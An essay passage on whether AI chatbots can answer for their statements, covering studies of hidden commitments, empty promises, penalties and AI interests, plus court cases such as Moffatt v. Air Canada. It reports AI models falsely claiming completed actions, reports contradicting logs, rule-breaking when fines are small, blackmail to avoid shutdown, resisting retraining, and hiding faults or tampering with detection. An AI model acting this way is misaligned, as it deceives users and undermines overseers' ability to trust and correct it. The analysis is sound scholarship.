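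If a different model took over after "His hunger", it could not use those stored results. It would have to read the text from the start and form its own plan, and might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models contains two successive minds, if it contains any. Moving the same model to another server is less disruptive, because the model rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript.

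The change of model makes little difference to most of what the traveller wants, since any capable model can defend or withdraw a statement it reads in the saved chat. It matters if she asks which line the chatbot meant. The old model may have been tracking the coast line without writing it down. If so, the new model can only guess, but its guess may still sound like a memory. Congdon expects that a conversation would stay coherent even if two models took turns writing it, a piece of a word at a time, though he hasn't tried it. If he is right, a fluent explanation in the morning is no evidence that it comes from the model that answered the night before.

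### An object that nobody had chosen

The old model may not have had any particular line in mind either. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this possibility with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A human player sticks to the object they chose. According to the paper, a chatbot of the time, asked to think of an object without naming it, would make up each answer as it went, to fit the answers before it. If the user gave up and asked what the object was, the chatbot would name something that fitted. If the user then regenerated that reply, the chatbot would sometimes name a different object that fitted equally well. This could not happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start.

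*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the case into a classroom exercise and compares it with a "surprise" version of the game described by John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions. Shanahan and colleagues themselves thought the shortcoming was easy to overcome, since the chatbot could write its object down in a monologue that the user doesn't see.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a stricter version. The user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". The experimenter removes all randomness until the user asks for the number, so the text and the model's internal state are the same in every run up to that point. If the model then answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference can only have arisen while it was producing the final answer. The model may have leaned towards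 7 all along, but it had not already chosen 7 in one run and 3 in the other. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed.

Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they could choose an object in their reasoning. This has not been enough because standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning after each turn, as Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the letters shown so far are "_a_er" and the user guesses P, which is correct if the secret word is "paper" but not if it is "later". A system that sees only the public conversation has the same information whichever word it picked, so it cannot reliably give the right reply in both cases. Baldelli and colleagues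 documented such failures in ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then tested four open reasoning models, with 50 games for each model and method. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A consistent player would confirm only the word it had revealed. When the researchers discarded the models' reasoning after each turn, the models were consistent in 2 to 12 per cent of games, compared with 82 to 98 per cent when all the reasoning was kept. When software had the models rewrite a short private note every turn, they were consistent in 76 to 100 per cent of games, with about a tenth as much text to store as when all the reasoning was kept.

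The results varied more when the models played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. Private notes raised one model's consistency from 26 to 96 per cent but another's only from 12 to 18. Commercial-style memory systems mostly helped little in either task, because they save the contents of the conversation, which don't include the secret.

Suppose a railway's chatbot says the last train leaves at 23:40, and a traveller asks the next morning which line it meant. A player who gives up on a guessing game and asks the chatbot for the word is in much the same position. If the chatbot settled on the coast line and the software kept a note of it, the chatbot can report what it meant. Otherwise it is choosing a line for the first time, and may choose one that makes 23:40 correct. Instead of relying on a note, the railway can more simply have the chatbot name the line in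 its original answer.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

A promise always needs someone to keep it later, whereas a claim about tonight's train needs someone to answer for it tomorrow only if something goes wrong. Suppose the traveller asks the chatbot to remind her to leave at 22:45 and it replies "Sure, I'll remind you". Most chatbots run only when a user sends a message, so she won't get the reminder unless the railway has added a scheduler.

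*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in a system's tools or software can carry out. The paper distinguishes this from a broken promise, which the speaker could have kept. The system may have no means of doing what it promised, such as sending an email, or it may not be running at the right time. The promise may also depend on a person the system cannot instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back".

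A chatbot may report "Done, reminder set" when it has set nothing, or it may promise a reminder but never use its working reminder tool. Tang and colleagues count both as failures. In each case, the user believes that someone has arranged a reminder.

The researchers put together 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember next time. They used these requests to test four small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 8 to 14 billion weights, in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had only basics such as a clock and a document search. The other three added either a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass cases to human staff.

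When the models had no tools and were not told when the system runs or what it remembers, 45.9 per cent of responses failed. The models made empty commitments in 37.2 per cent of responses and falsely reported completing actions in 8.7 per cent. The worst model failed in about 60 per cent of its responses and the best in about 35 per cent. The models responded correctly in another 41 per cent of cases, by openly declining or telling users how to get what they wanted themselves.

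GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4 per cent of its responses under the same conditions and never falsely reported an action in 5,860 responses across all conditions. It also graded all the models' responses, including its own. Its low failure rate came mostly from declining. When it had a scheduler, it used it for about 35 per cent of requests and often asked for details first.

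The 45.9 per cent figure is probably too high for these small models in general. The automatic checker tended to flag harmless replies, and after allowing for all such disagreements with human annotators, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5 per cent or more. They also wrote over half of the requests from templates, which produced more failures than the requests they took from real voice-assistant and customer-support data. In logs of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants had no tools, they estimate only about 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, because few people asked for anything to happen later. More people make such requests now that companies sell assistants as agents.

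Whether a promise is empty depends at least as much on the deployer as on the model. A system can keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" only if the deployer has provided a scheduler and the model uses it to set the reminder. Adding a scheduler cut the small models' failure rate to 14.8 per cent, but they still promised to send emails and remember preferences, which a scheduler doesn't help with.

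The role a deployer chooses also affects what the models promise. When the instructions cast the models as customer support for an energy company and gave them no tools, 27 per cent of their promises were that a colleague or the team would do something, compared with about 1 per cent for a general assistant. A railway's chatbot, in a similar role, might well tell a stranded traveller that someone will ring her back. Such promises were no longer empty once the models could pass cases to staff.

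### What it costs to prevent empty promises

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, they added a few facts to the instructions, such as that the system cannot act between messages. In the second, they added orders that told the model to use the right tool immediately or admit that it could not do the task. In the third, they ran their checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the four small models. "Needless refusals" are refusals of requests that the system could have carried out.

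| Remedy | Failures with no tools (45.9% before) | Failures with a scheduler (14.8% before) | Needless refusals with a scheduler (about 7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the system | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Orders to use a tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting replies | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Any deployer could add the facts today with almost no effort. They helped a great deal when the honest answer was always no, but they did nothing to make the models use a scheduler. The orders made the models more cautious, so they turned down requests for reminders they could have set. Rewriting worked best overall, but it requires an extra check on every reply and depends on the checker's accuracy.

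The failure rate also doesn't show that rewriting changes only what the chatbot tells the traveller, not what the system has done. If no reminder was set, the rewritten message admits this instead of promising one. She is better off, because she can set an alarm on her phone. But if the railway wants its chatbot to keep promises, it has to make sure that the scheduler receives the request. Its software could withhold "I'll remind you" until a reminder exists.

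### What agents do after they have said something

A system with the right tools may still fail to do what it announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six simple games. In one, players share a lake whose fish stock collapses if the group takes too many. Each player publicly announces how many fish it will take, then privately chooses the actual number. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and their written reasoning mostly showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

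This is weaker evidence about promises than the figure suggests. The announcements carried no penalty and were not binding, and some departures from them left the model better off without harming the group. More importantly, the experimenters chose the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. Shi and colleagues argue that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own. But a clerk has less reason to work on Sunday if his manager announced it without asking him than if he volunteered. This difference may matter less for language models, since Huang and Zhang found that they tend to stand by answers researchers have inserted under their names. Settling the question would require an experiment in which models make their own announcements.

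Tang and colleagues summarise several other studies from 2026 in which agents themselves made promises or reports. Kwan Soo Shin found that agents agree to instructions about how to carry out a task and then break them in the same turn. Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed to have completed work they had not finished, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports did not match the logs of what they had done. In separate studies, Liu and Gabriel and Zhang and colleagues found that agents fail to act on intentions they were supposed to carry out later.

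In most of these cases the agent was still running and could still read its own words. A lasting speaker is therefore necessary for keeping a commitment but far from sufficient. Deployers also have to check an agent's report of its work against the log, just as they would check a chatbot's claim to have consulted the timetable.

### Memory, amnesia and changes of staff

Engineers could reasonably reply that they can build everything missing so far. The railway could save every chat, keep private notes of what the chatbot meant, attach a scheduler and give the service one permanent name. The Hangman experiments and the scheduler results suggest that much of this already works, at least with good models.

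A speaker doesn't need to remember a statement to answer for it, as people with amnesia show. Suppose a clerk with a brain injury forgets every conversation within an hour. If a traveller he misinformed plays him a recording, he can recognise his own voice, admit the mistake and take the claim back. A chatbot that reads yesterday's chat has just as good a record of what it said.

A recording only proves that the clerk was the one who spoke, which would be true without it. On the thread view, however, a running copy of the chatbot becomes the successor of the one that spoke by receiving the record. The railway could give the same chat to five copies at once, and each would have an equal claim to be the traveller's informant. If three withdrew the statement about 23:40 and two defended it, nothing about the copies themselves would determine whether it still stood.

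Chalmers uses a closer human comparison, the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure divides office workers' memories so that they know nothing of home while at work and nothing of work while at home. He leans towards the view that psychological continuity matters more to identity than the body does. On that view, if the clerk had undergone the procedure, the man the traveller met in the street after his shift would not be the one who had told her 23:40. He would still lose his income if she got the clerk sacked. Two people who share a body share many of the consequences of what either one says, but it is not obvious that two copies of a chatbot share anything comparable.

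Organisations make rules for successors. When a clerk retires, the railway gives his replacement access to the files and the authority to correct what he told people. The new clerk need not remember the old one's conversations or resemble him. The railway can likewise decide that its service has one official record, that the current model may amend it, and that an entry marked as withdrawn is withdrawn in every chat. The five copies would then cause no more confusion than five clerks at five windows, since a traveller could check the record to see whether 23:40 still stood.

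Under those rules, the railway is the lasting party to the commitment. One could try to design an institution that gave the AI systems themselves more of that role. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the problem of telling AI agents apart for purposes of liability, and *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes a proposed "A-corp", a legal entity that humans would own and a changing collection of AIs would run. It could make contracts in its own name and people could sue it. Even then, the corporation would be the party that lasted from one model to the next, and a traveller with a complaint about 23:40 would address it to the A-corp, whichever models were running it that morning.

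## Whether anything can be at stake for an AI system

If a court ordered an A-corp to pay a traveller's taxi fare, the corporation would have less money, but it is not obvious that the AI systems running it would be worse off. Having something to lose is the most disputed of the four conditions for holding a speaker to a statement. Peirce built his account of assertion on this condition, and Butlin and Viebahn argue that chatbots cannot assert anything, because losing credibility is not bad for them. One way to judge whether stakes matter is to ask what they do for people who rely on a speaker, and whether something else could do the same.

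### Four jobs

Suppose the railway takes £40 from a clerk's wages for every wrong time he gives, and hands it to the traveller he misled. The rule deters careless answers by giving him a reason to check the board before he speaks. When he gives a time, the traveller can also infer that he is confident, since otherwise he would probably have said he wasn't sure. If he is wrong, the £40 compensates her for her taxi. The rule also gives blame a fitting target, because the person who misled her feels the consequence.

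One penalty can do all four jobs at once, but the jobs are separate. An insurer who pays for the taxi compensates the traveller without giving the clerk any reason to take care, whereas damage to his reputation deters him but leaves her uncompensated. Theories of assertion also differ in emphasis. Shapiro reports that the philosopher Mitchell Green takes asserters to stake their credibility on having a justified belief, an account mainly concerned with the signal of confidence.

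*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives a different list of what sanctions on AI agents could achieve: deterring other agents, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty agent out of use, or reforming it. Removal and reform do not require the agent to have anything at stake, since a railway can withdraw or repair a ticket machine.

### The price of a falsehood

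Some invented numbers show what deterrence requires. A taxi firm pays the clerk £10 each time he falsely tells a traveller that the last train has gone. The railway discovers one such lie in five, and each discovery costs him an amount L in fines, lost promotion and lost esteem. He loses 0.2 × L per lie on average, so honesty pays only if

0.2 × L > 10, which means L > 50.

Suppose a railway clerk gains £10 from each lie and the railway catches one lie in five. If he loses £40 each time he is caught, a hundred lies earn him £1,000 and cost him £800, so he comes out ahead. If he loses £60 each time, they cost him £1,200, and he comes out behind. If he loses only £30, he will profit from lying unless the railway catches at least a third of his lies. The same calculation applies to carelessness if the £10 stands for the trouble he saves by not looking at the board. Carelessness is a better comparison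 for chatbots, since most of their false statements are mistakes.

Detection may be hardest with the speakers whom people trust most. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, build this into a simulated marketplace where language models write product listings. Buyers scrutinise a highly rated seller less, so fewer of them complain when it misleads them. The platform cannot check the listings and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation according to the formula

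penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the complaint rate, τ is the complaint rate the platform treats as noise, and c sets the overall severity. In the simulation, λ is about 3.6 and τ about 0.075. For the same complaint rate, a seller with the best possible reputation therefore loses 4.6 times as much as one with the worst, and a seller with a 7 per cent complaint rate loses nothing. The value of λ is based on an assumption about how trust reduces scrutiny, not on data from real buyers, but the principle applies to any well-regarded source.

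A human clerk chooses the words and also bears L, but when the railway's chatbot gives a wrong time, the railway bears it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this mismatch changes when a penalty affects behaviour. A human operator knows before acting that misconduct could damage their career, whereas with an AI agent, people investigate afterwards and change the system. The railway can still do the deterrence sum when it decides which chatbot to use and how thoroughly to test it, but the sum doesn't affect the chatbot's choice of sentence unless something brings it into that choice.

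### How models respond to penalties

Arbel and colleagues think that penalties can influence AI systems directly. They argue that a capable agent pursues goals and adapts when the consequences of its options change, so it will avoid conduct if the resulting sanction would set back its goals. They think this holds whether or not the agent is conscious. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise suggests that software agents may restrain themselves if they know that others can call them to account.

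Experiments support this only in part. Yang and colleagues told their merchants to be honest, but under pressure to win sales the models still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent. They then compared merchants whose ratings and sales could fall after complaints with merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote. Those that could lose sales fabricated much less, helped by a short note that the software added whenever their rating fell, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have harmed them. A placebo note added at the same moments showed that the improvement was not just a reaction to extra text. Merely stating the reputation rule in the instructions did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

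Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty. The models responded to lost sales because the experiment had given them the task of attracting buyers. A merchant asked to write listings for practice would have had nothing at stake.

A penalty can also reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a regulation required an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. When the researchers stated the rule without a penalty, ten models always obeyed it. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve models obeyed less often, with Gemini 3 Flash falling from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4 31B from 100 to 48. The other five still obeyed every time.

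The fine only matched the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule, and the company would probably never pay it. If "unlikely" meant one audit in five, the fine would have had to exceed $12,000 to make compliance worthwhile. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. Some people treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, and some models seem to do the same, so a small stake can be worse than none.

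The company would have paid the fine, so the models that changed supplier were responding to somebody else's loss. This suggests that stakes can influence a system that has none of its own. A railway could apply this by having its chatbot consider the consequences of misleading travellers, although Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest that a flat rule against guessing would work better with some models.

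Penalties that AI agents impose on one another have worked poorly so far. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pool and can then pay to punish others. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but language-model agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. The agents tended to punish the wrong players, though, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond if people punished the right ones.

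### Bad ratings, lost users and replacement

Chatbots that make mistakes already face consequences of a sort, such as retraining after bad ratings. Arbel and colleagues say that training builds responses to incentives into a model, and they compare part of the process to reprimanding a puppy that urinates indoors. But a puppy presumably dislikes the reprimand, whereas a low training score is a number that a program uses to calculate new weights. DeBardeleben calls such updates engineering feedback and distinguishes them from accountability. In his view, training can make false statements rarer without deterring anyone.

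That seems right for a system without settled goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues also describe systems that resist changes to their goals because they predict that they would then achieve less of what they currently aim for. Retraining would be a loss by such a system's standards. But the threat of retraining would then push it towards answers that raters like, which are not always true.

When a chatbot loses users, the developer loses income and the railway has to pay more clerks. The model's weights stay the same, though, and a copy that is answering one traveller cannot tell that others have stopped asking. Fewer users also mean fewer conversations, but it is hard to name anyone who suffers because a conversation never starts. A deployer could tell the chatbot to attract as many users as possible. Losing users would then set back the chatbot's goal, as losing sales did for Yang's merchants,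 but the chatbot would also have a reason to tell travellers what they wanted to hear.

Replacement looks more like a penalty because it ends a model's use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown. In some experiments, models have attempted blackmail to avoid it. But developers also replace accurate models when they have better ones. If the railway is going to dismiss a clerk on 1 May whatever he says, the dismissal gives him no reason to be careful in April. Replacement would deter false statements only if developers kept accurate models in service longer and the models took this into account.

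It is also unclear which systems would lose anything by being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all copies of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation does little to set those goals back, because the other copies can carry on. If each conversation has its own goals, ending it is a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. That would reassure a system whose goals belong to the weights, but not one whose goals belong to a single conversation.

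Engineers could try to make replacement matter more to a system by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. The taxi example shows why. When L is 60 and the railway catches one lie in five, each lie costs the clerk £12 on average, so he has no reason to lie. If he can destroy evidence so that the railway catches only one in twenty, the average cost falls to £3 and lying is profitable again. The larger L is, the more he gains by hiding what he did. A heavier penalty therefore helps only if the speaker cannot tamper with detection, and an AI agent with access to its own logs may be well placed to do so.

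### Goals and interests

*No One to Blame* (2026) takes the sceptical view that AI systems lack subjectivity, consciousness, a concept of punishment and the ability to learn from sanctions, so holding them to account would leave out something essential. The claim about learning goes too far, since Yang's merchants changed their listings after losing sales, but that does not show that anything was bad for them. Williams and Bayne note that other philosophers also stress that language models have no interests of their own.

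DeBardeleben reaches a sceptical conclusion without taking a position on consciousness. He says that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves. He also distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. For example, an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation may predict that loosening an error tolerance will hide a fault in the model, and do it anyway because the simulation will then finish. A scientist who did this would know that being found out could ruin her career. The agent can predict the discovery just as well, but it has no career.

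Other researchers take AI interests more seriously. Simon Goldstein, who wrote *How to Count AIs* with Arbel and Salib, argues with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that, according to a range of leading theories of mind and wellbeing, some existing AI systems can fare well or badly, and that this could be true even if they are not conscious. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Butlin, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start preparing. This is consistent with Butlin's argument about assertion, in which he denies interests to current chatbots but not to every possible system.

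Much of the disagreement is about whether having goals is enough for having interests. A chess program aims at checkmate, and losing its queen sets it back, but few people think this harms the program. If wellbeing consists of satisfied desires, then chess programs can be harmed unless there is some reason their aims don't count as desires. Those who think only conscious beings can be harmed have to explain why an unconscious agent isn't harmed when a project it has pursued for years fails.

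Whether anything can be at stake for an AI system matters a great deal for blame but little for deterrence, since a penalty can work by obstructing a goal. When the traveller reproaches the clerk, she wants him to mind having misled her, and not just to change his future answers, which a repaired ticket machine could do. This demand is even harder for a chatbot to meet because, as Löhr points out, spoken commitments hold between particular people, so her reproach would have to matter to whichever system owed her the truth.

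Having interests would not be enough either. A chatbot might be conscious and dislike hostile messages, yet come to no harm when a polite traveller stopped believing it. A false statement would put something at stake for the system only if losing credibility were bad for it. Engineers could perhaps arrange this by making the system suffer whenever people trusted it less. They would then have created something that can be hurt so that travellers could punish it, which is hard to justify for the sake of more careful answers about train times.

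### Adding stakes by design

Less drastic proposals attach money, records or permissions to AI agents. Under any of them, an agent can escape a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, as the owners of a failed company can start again under another name. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that registrars issue lasting identities, linked to a human operator where there is one, and that any new agent from a sanctioned operator start on probation. Any lasting penalty requires a registered identity, but the identity alone does little more than show the misled traveller where to send her complaint.

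The register also has to identify correctly what counts as a single agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. Similarly, if a register treated every copy of a chatbot as a separate agent, a court could penalise one copy while the others carried on pursuing the same goal.

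A reputation record can deter a company that needs customers, and perhaps an agent whose task depends on them. Listeners can use it to see how often a source has been right, but not how confident the source is about a particular claim, and it does not compensate anyone who was misled. It must also allow for mistaken complaints, as Yang's formula does, or it will penalize accurate sources too.

A bond is money that an operator deposits and forfeits if a statement proves false. If the size of the bond varied from answer to answer, it could show confidence. Suppose that the railway gains £2 in extra custom from each answer it backs with a £50 bond, and that every error comes to light. If the answer is true with probability q, backing it costs (1 − q) × £50 on average. A railway that wants to avoid losing money will therefore back only answers that are more than 96 per cent likely to be true.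 The traveller can learn from the bond even though the chatbot owns none of the money. But the software must set the bond using a measure of confidence that tracks the truth, and Kumaran found that the confidence that models express in words tracks it rather poorly.

Bonds can also compensate people, but only up to the bond's value. Leibo and colleagues take their model from Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of that fund. They suggest that AI agents could similarly be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. If the railway's chatbot gave a hundred travellers the same wrong time and each needed a £40 taxi, a fund of £1,000 would cover only 25 of the fares.

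Insurance could cover all hundred, but it weakens deterrence. If the insurer pays every claim, the railway's L shrinks to whatever the claims add to its premium. An insurer could restore some of the pressure by testing chatbots and charging more for inaccurate ones. This pressure would be useful because it would fall on the railway, which can choose a better chatbot.

An A-corp would go further by letting AI systems lose resources they need. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents with almost any goal need money and computing power, so the systems running an A-corp would take care to avoid damages. Careless A-corps would run out of funds and disappear. This might well deter agents that pursue plans over months. It is less likely to affect a model that answers one question about a train and stops, because it has no plans that require money.

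None of these arrangements provides a fitting target for blame. In maritime law, as Leibo and colleagues explain, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owner is out of reach. The claimant gets her money, but nobody thinks the ship deserved to be seized. The same would be true if a court seized an AI agent's funds or suspended its software. Leibo and colleagues think such sanctions might still satisfy people's need for justice. But they might satisfy it too easily if the railway made a show of switching off one chatbot and then bought another without testing it either.

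### People with little to lose

If every speaker needed something to lose, some people could not assert anything. Anonymous writers are the most common example. Goldberg argues in *Anonymous Assertions* (2013) that speakers and listeners can reasonably expect less of one another when there are few ways to enforce the responsibilities that come with speech. Pagin concludes that anonymous speakers take on hardly any commitments, which would be a problem for theories that define assertion by commitment.

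Marsili replies by distinguishing what others are entitled to do to a speaker from what they are able to do. Someone who makes a false prank call from an isolated public phone can be sure that nobody will trace him, just as a chef can be sure that a customer will never know he spat in the soup. Neither will be penalized, but anyone who found out would be entitled to blame them, and for Marsili liability consists in that entitlement. The distinction also explains Goldberg's observation. An anonymous speaker knows that he won't be penalized for a falsehood, and listeners know that he knows this, so they lose one of their usual reasons to believe him.

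The dying are a harder case, since no one can penalise them later even if everyone knows who they are. Suppose a man on his deathbed tells his daughter where he has hidden her inheritance, and dies before she can look. He has plainly asserted something, and if he lied, she may resent him for the rest of her life. He may care how she remembers him, so perhaps he has something to lose. Courts that traditionally admitted dying declarations as evidence also looked for a stake, and found it in the fear of divine judgment. Shapiro allows that someone who believes in damnation could take responsibility for a claim by declaring that he'll be damned if it is false.

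People too poor to be worth suing show that money is only one kind of stake. A penniless man who misdirects a traveller can't pay for the taxi she then needs, but he can still lose his friends' trust, and she can blame him as readily as she could blame a rich man.

A defender of Peirce can say that all these people belong to a practice in which speakers generally have something to lose. Listeners learn to rely on assertions from people who have to live with what they said, and the exceptions benefit from that reliance. A chatbot may not benefit in the same way. If someone traces the prank caller, there is a person to blame, and if the dying man recovers, his daughter can confront him. Circumstances protect them from sanctions they could otherwise face. A traveller who traces the chatbot's answer of 23:40 to its source will find weights, a transcript and servers. If the sceptics about AI interests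 are right, there would be nothing there to sanction even if she could remove every practical obstacle.

But the defence also implies that stakes may be necessary for the practice without being necessary for every speaker, since one speaker can do without them as long as enough others have them. Chatbots could then count as further exceptions, though this is easier to accept while they are rare. People can take a stranger's word on the telephone because most callers are not pranksters. If travellers got nearly all their train times from systems with nothing to lose, the habits of human speakers would no longer give them much reason to believe the answers. They would have to rely on the railway's tests and on the money it was prepared to forfeit.

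## Who answers for AI statements in courts, journals and software projects

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It did not have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything, and most institutions that have dealt with AI statements have also avoided that question.

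### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). The case is famous for that argument, though Air Canada may never have made it explicitly. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had built it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a more capable system could be a speaker in its own right.

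Moffatt won on grounds of negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, another Canadian firm, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading representation through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. The claim did not require anyone at Air Canada to have seen or believed the answer. The tribunal thus treated the words as the airline's own, much as they would be under the proxy view. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

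Because a negligence claim requires carelessness, a railway that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and found very few errors could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a traveller misled by a rare error might lose her case. Her position would be close to Löhr's case of a single false statement for which nobody seems to owe the listener anything. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts, although Air Canada said it would comply with this one.

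### False statements about other people

Unlike Moffatt, people whom a chatbot defames often took no part in the conversation, so they may learn of the statement late or never.

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to the summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon discovered the error and didn't publish the claim. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, since the chat included a warning that ChatGPT could not open the document and OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had suffered no loss. Walters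 had not asked OpenAI for a retraction before suing.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges a more tangible loss. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers who cancelled contracts in late 2024 told the company they did so because they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and the case had not reached trial by the end of that year. If the customers' accounts are accurate, they acted on the kind of output that the Georgia court thought a reasonable reader would discount.

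A German court has since held a company directly liable for AI output. Google's search engine often shows an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above its links. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that when users searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices and described subscription traps. It had confused the publishers with other firms. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims or face fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

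Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, reports that the judges rejected this because the Overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The Georgia case differed partly because Riehl had received a warning about the very answer he was reading and did not believe the answer, whereas Google relied on people's general knowledge that AI makes mistakes. The Munich court's approach seems better suited to search results, because people who look up a company's reputation usually want to act on what they find.

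PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that a search on 10 February 2026 produced much the same answer even though the publishers had sent Google a formal warning. On Ludwig's account of spokespeople, a principal that knows what its proxy has said and does nothing may be endorsing it. In January, Google could have said that nobody there had seen the claim, but it no longer had that excuse after receiving the warning.

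The ruling could still change. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes it in a commentary as preliminary, with a temporary injunction, and Connor reports that Google said it would appeal.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

American companies may also argue that the First Amendment's protection of speech limits what courts and legislatures can do about chatbot output. Character Technologies raised this defence after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died following months of conversations with one of its AI characters. In *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, Branum (2026) reports that Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She let the negligence and product liability claims go ahead, but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive the output. The parties settled in January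 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

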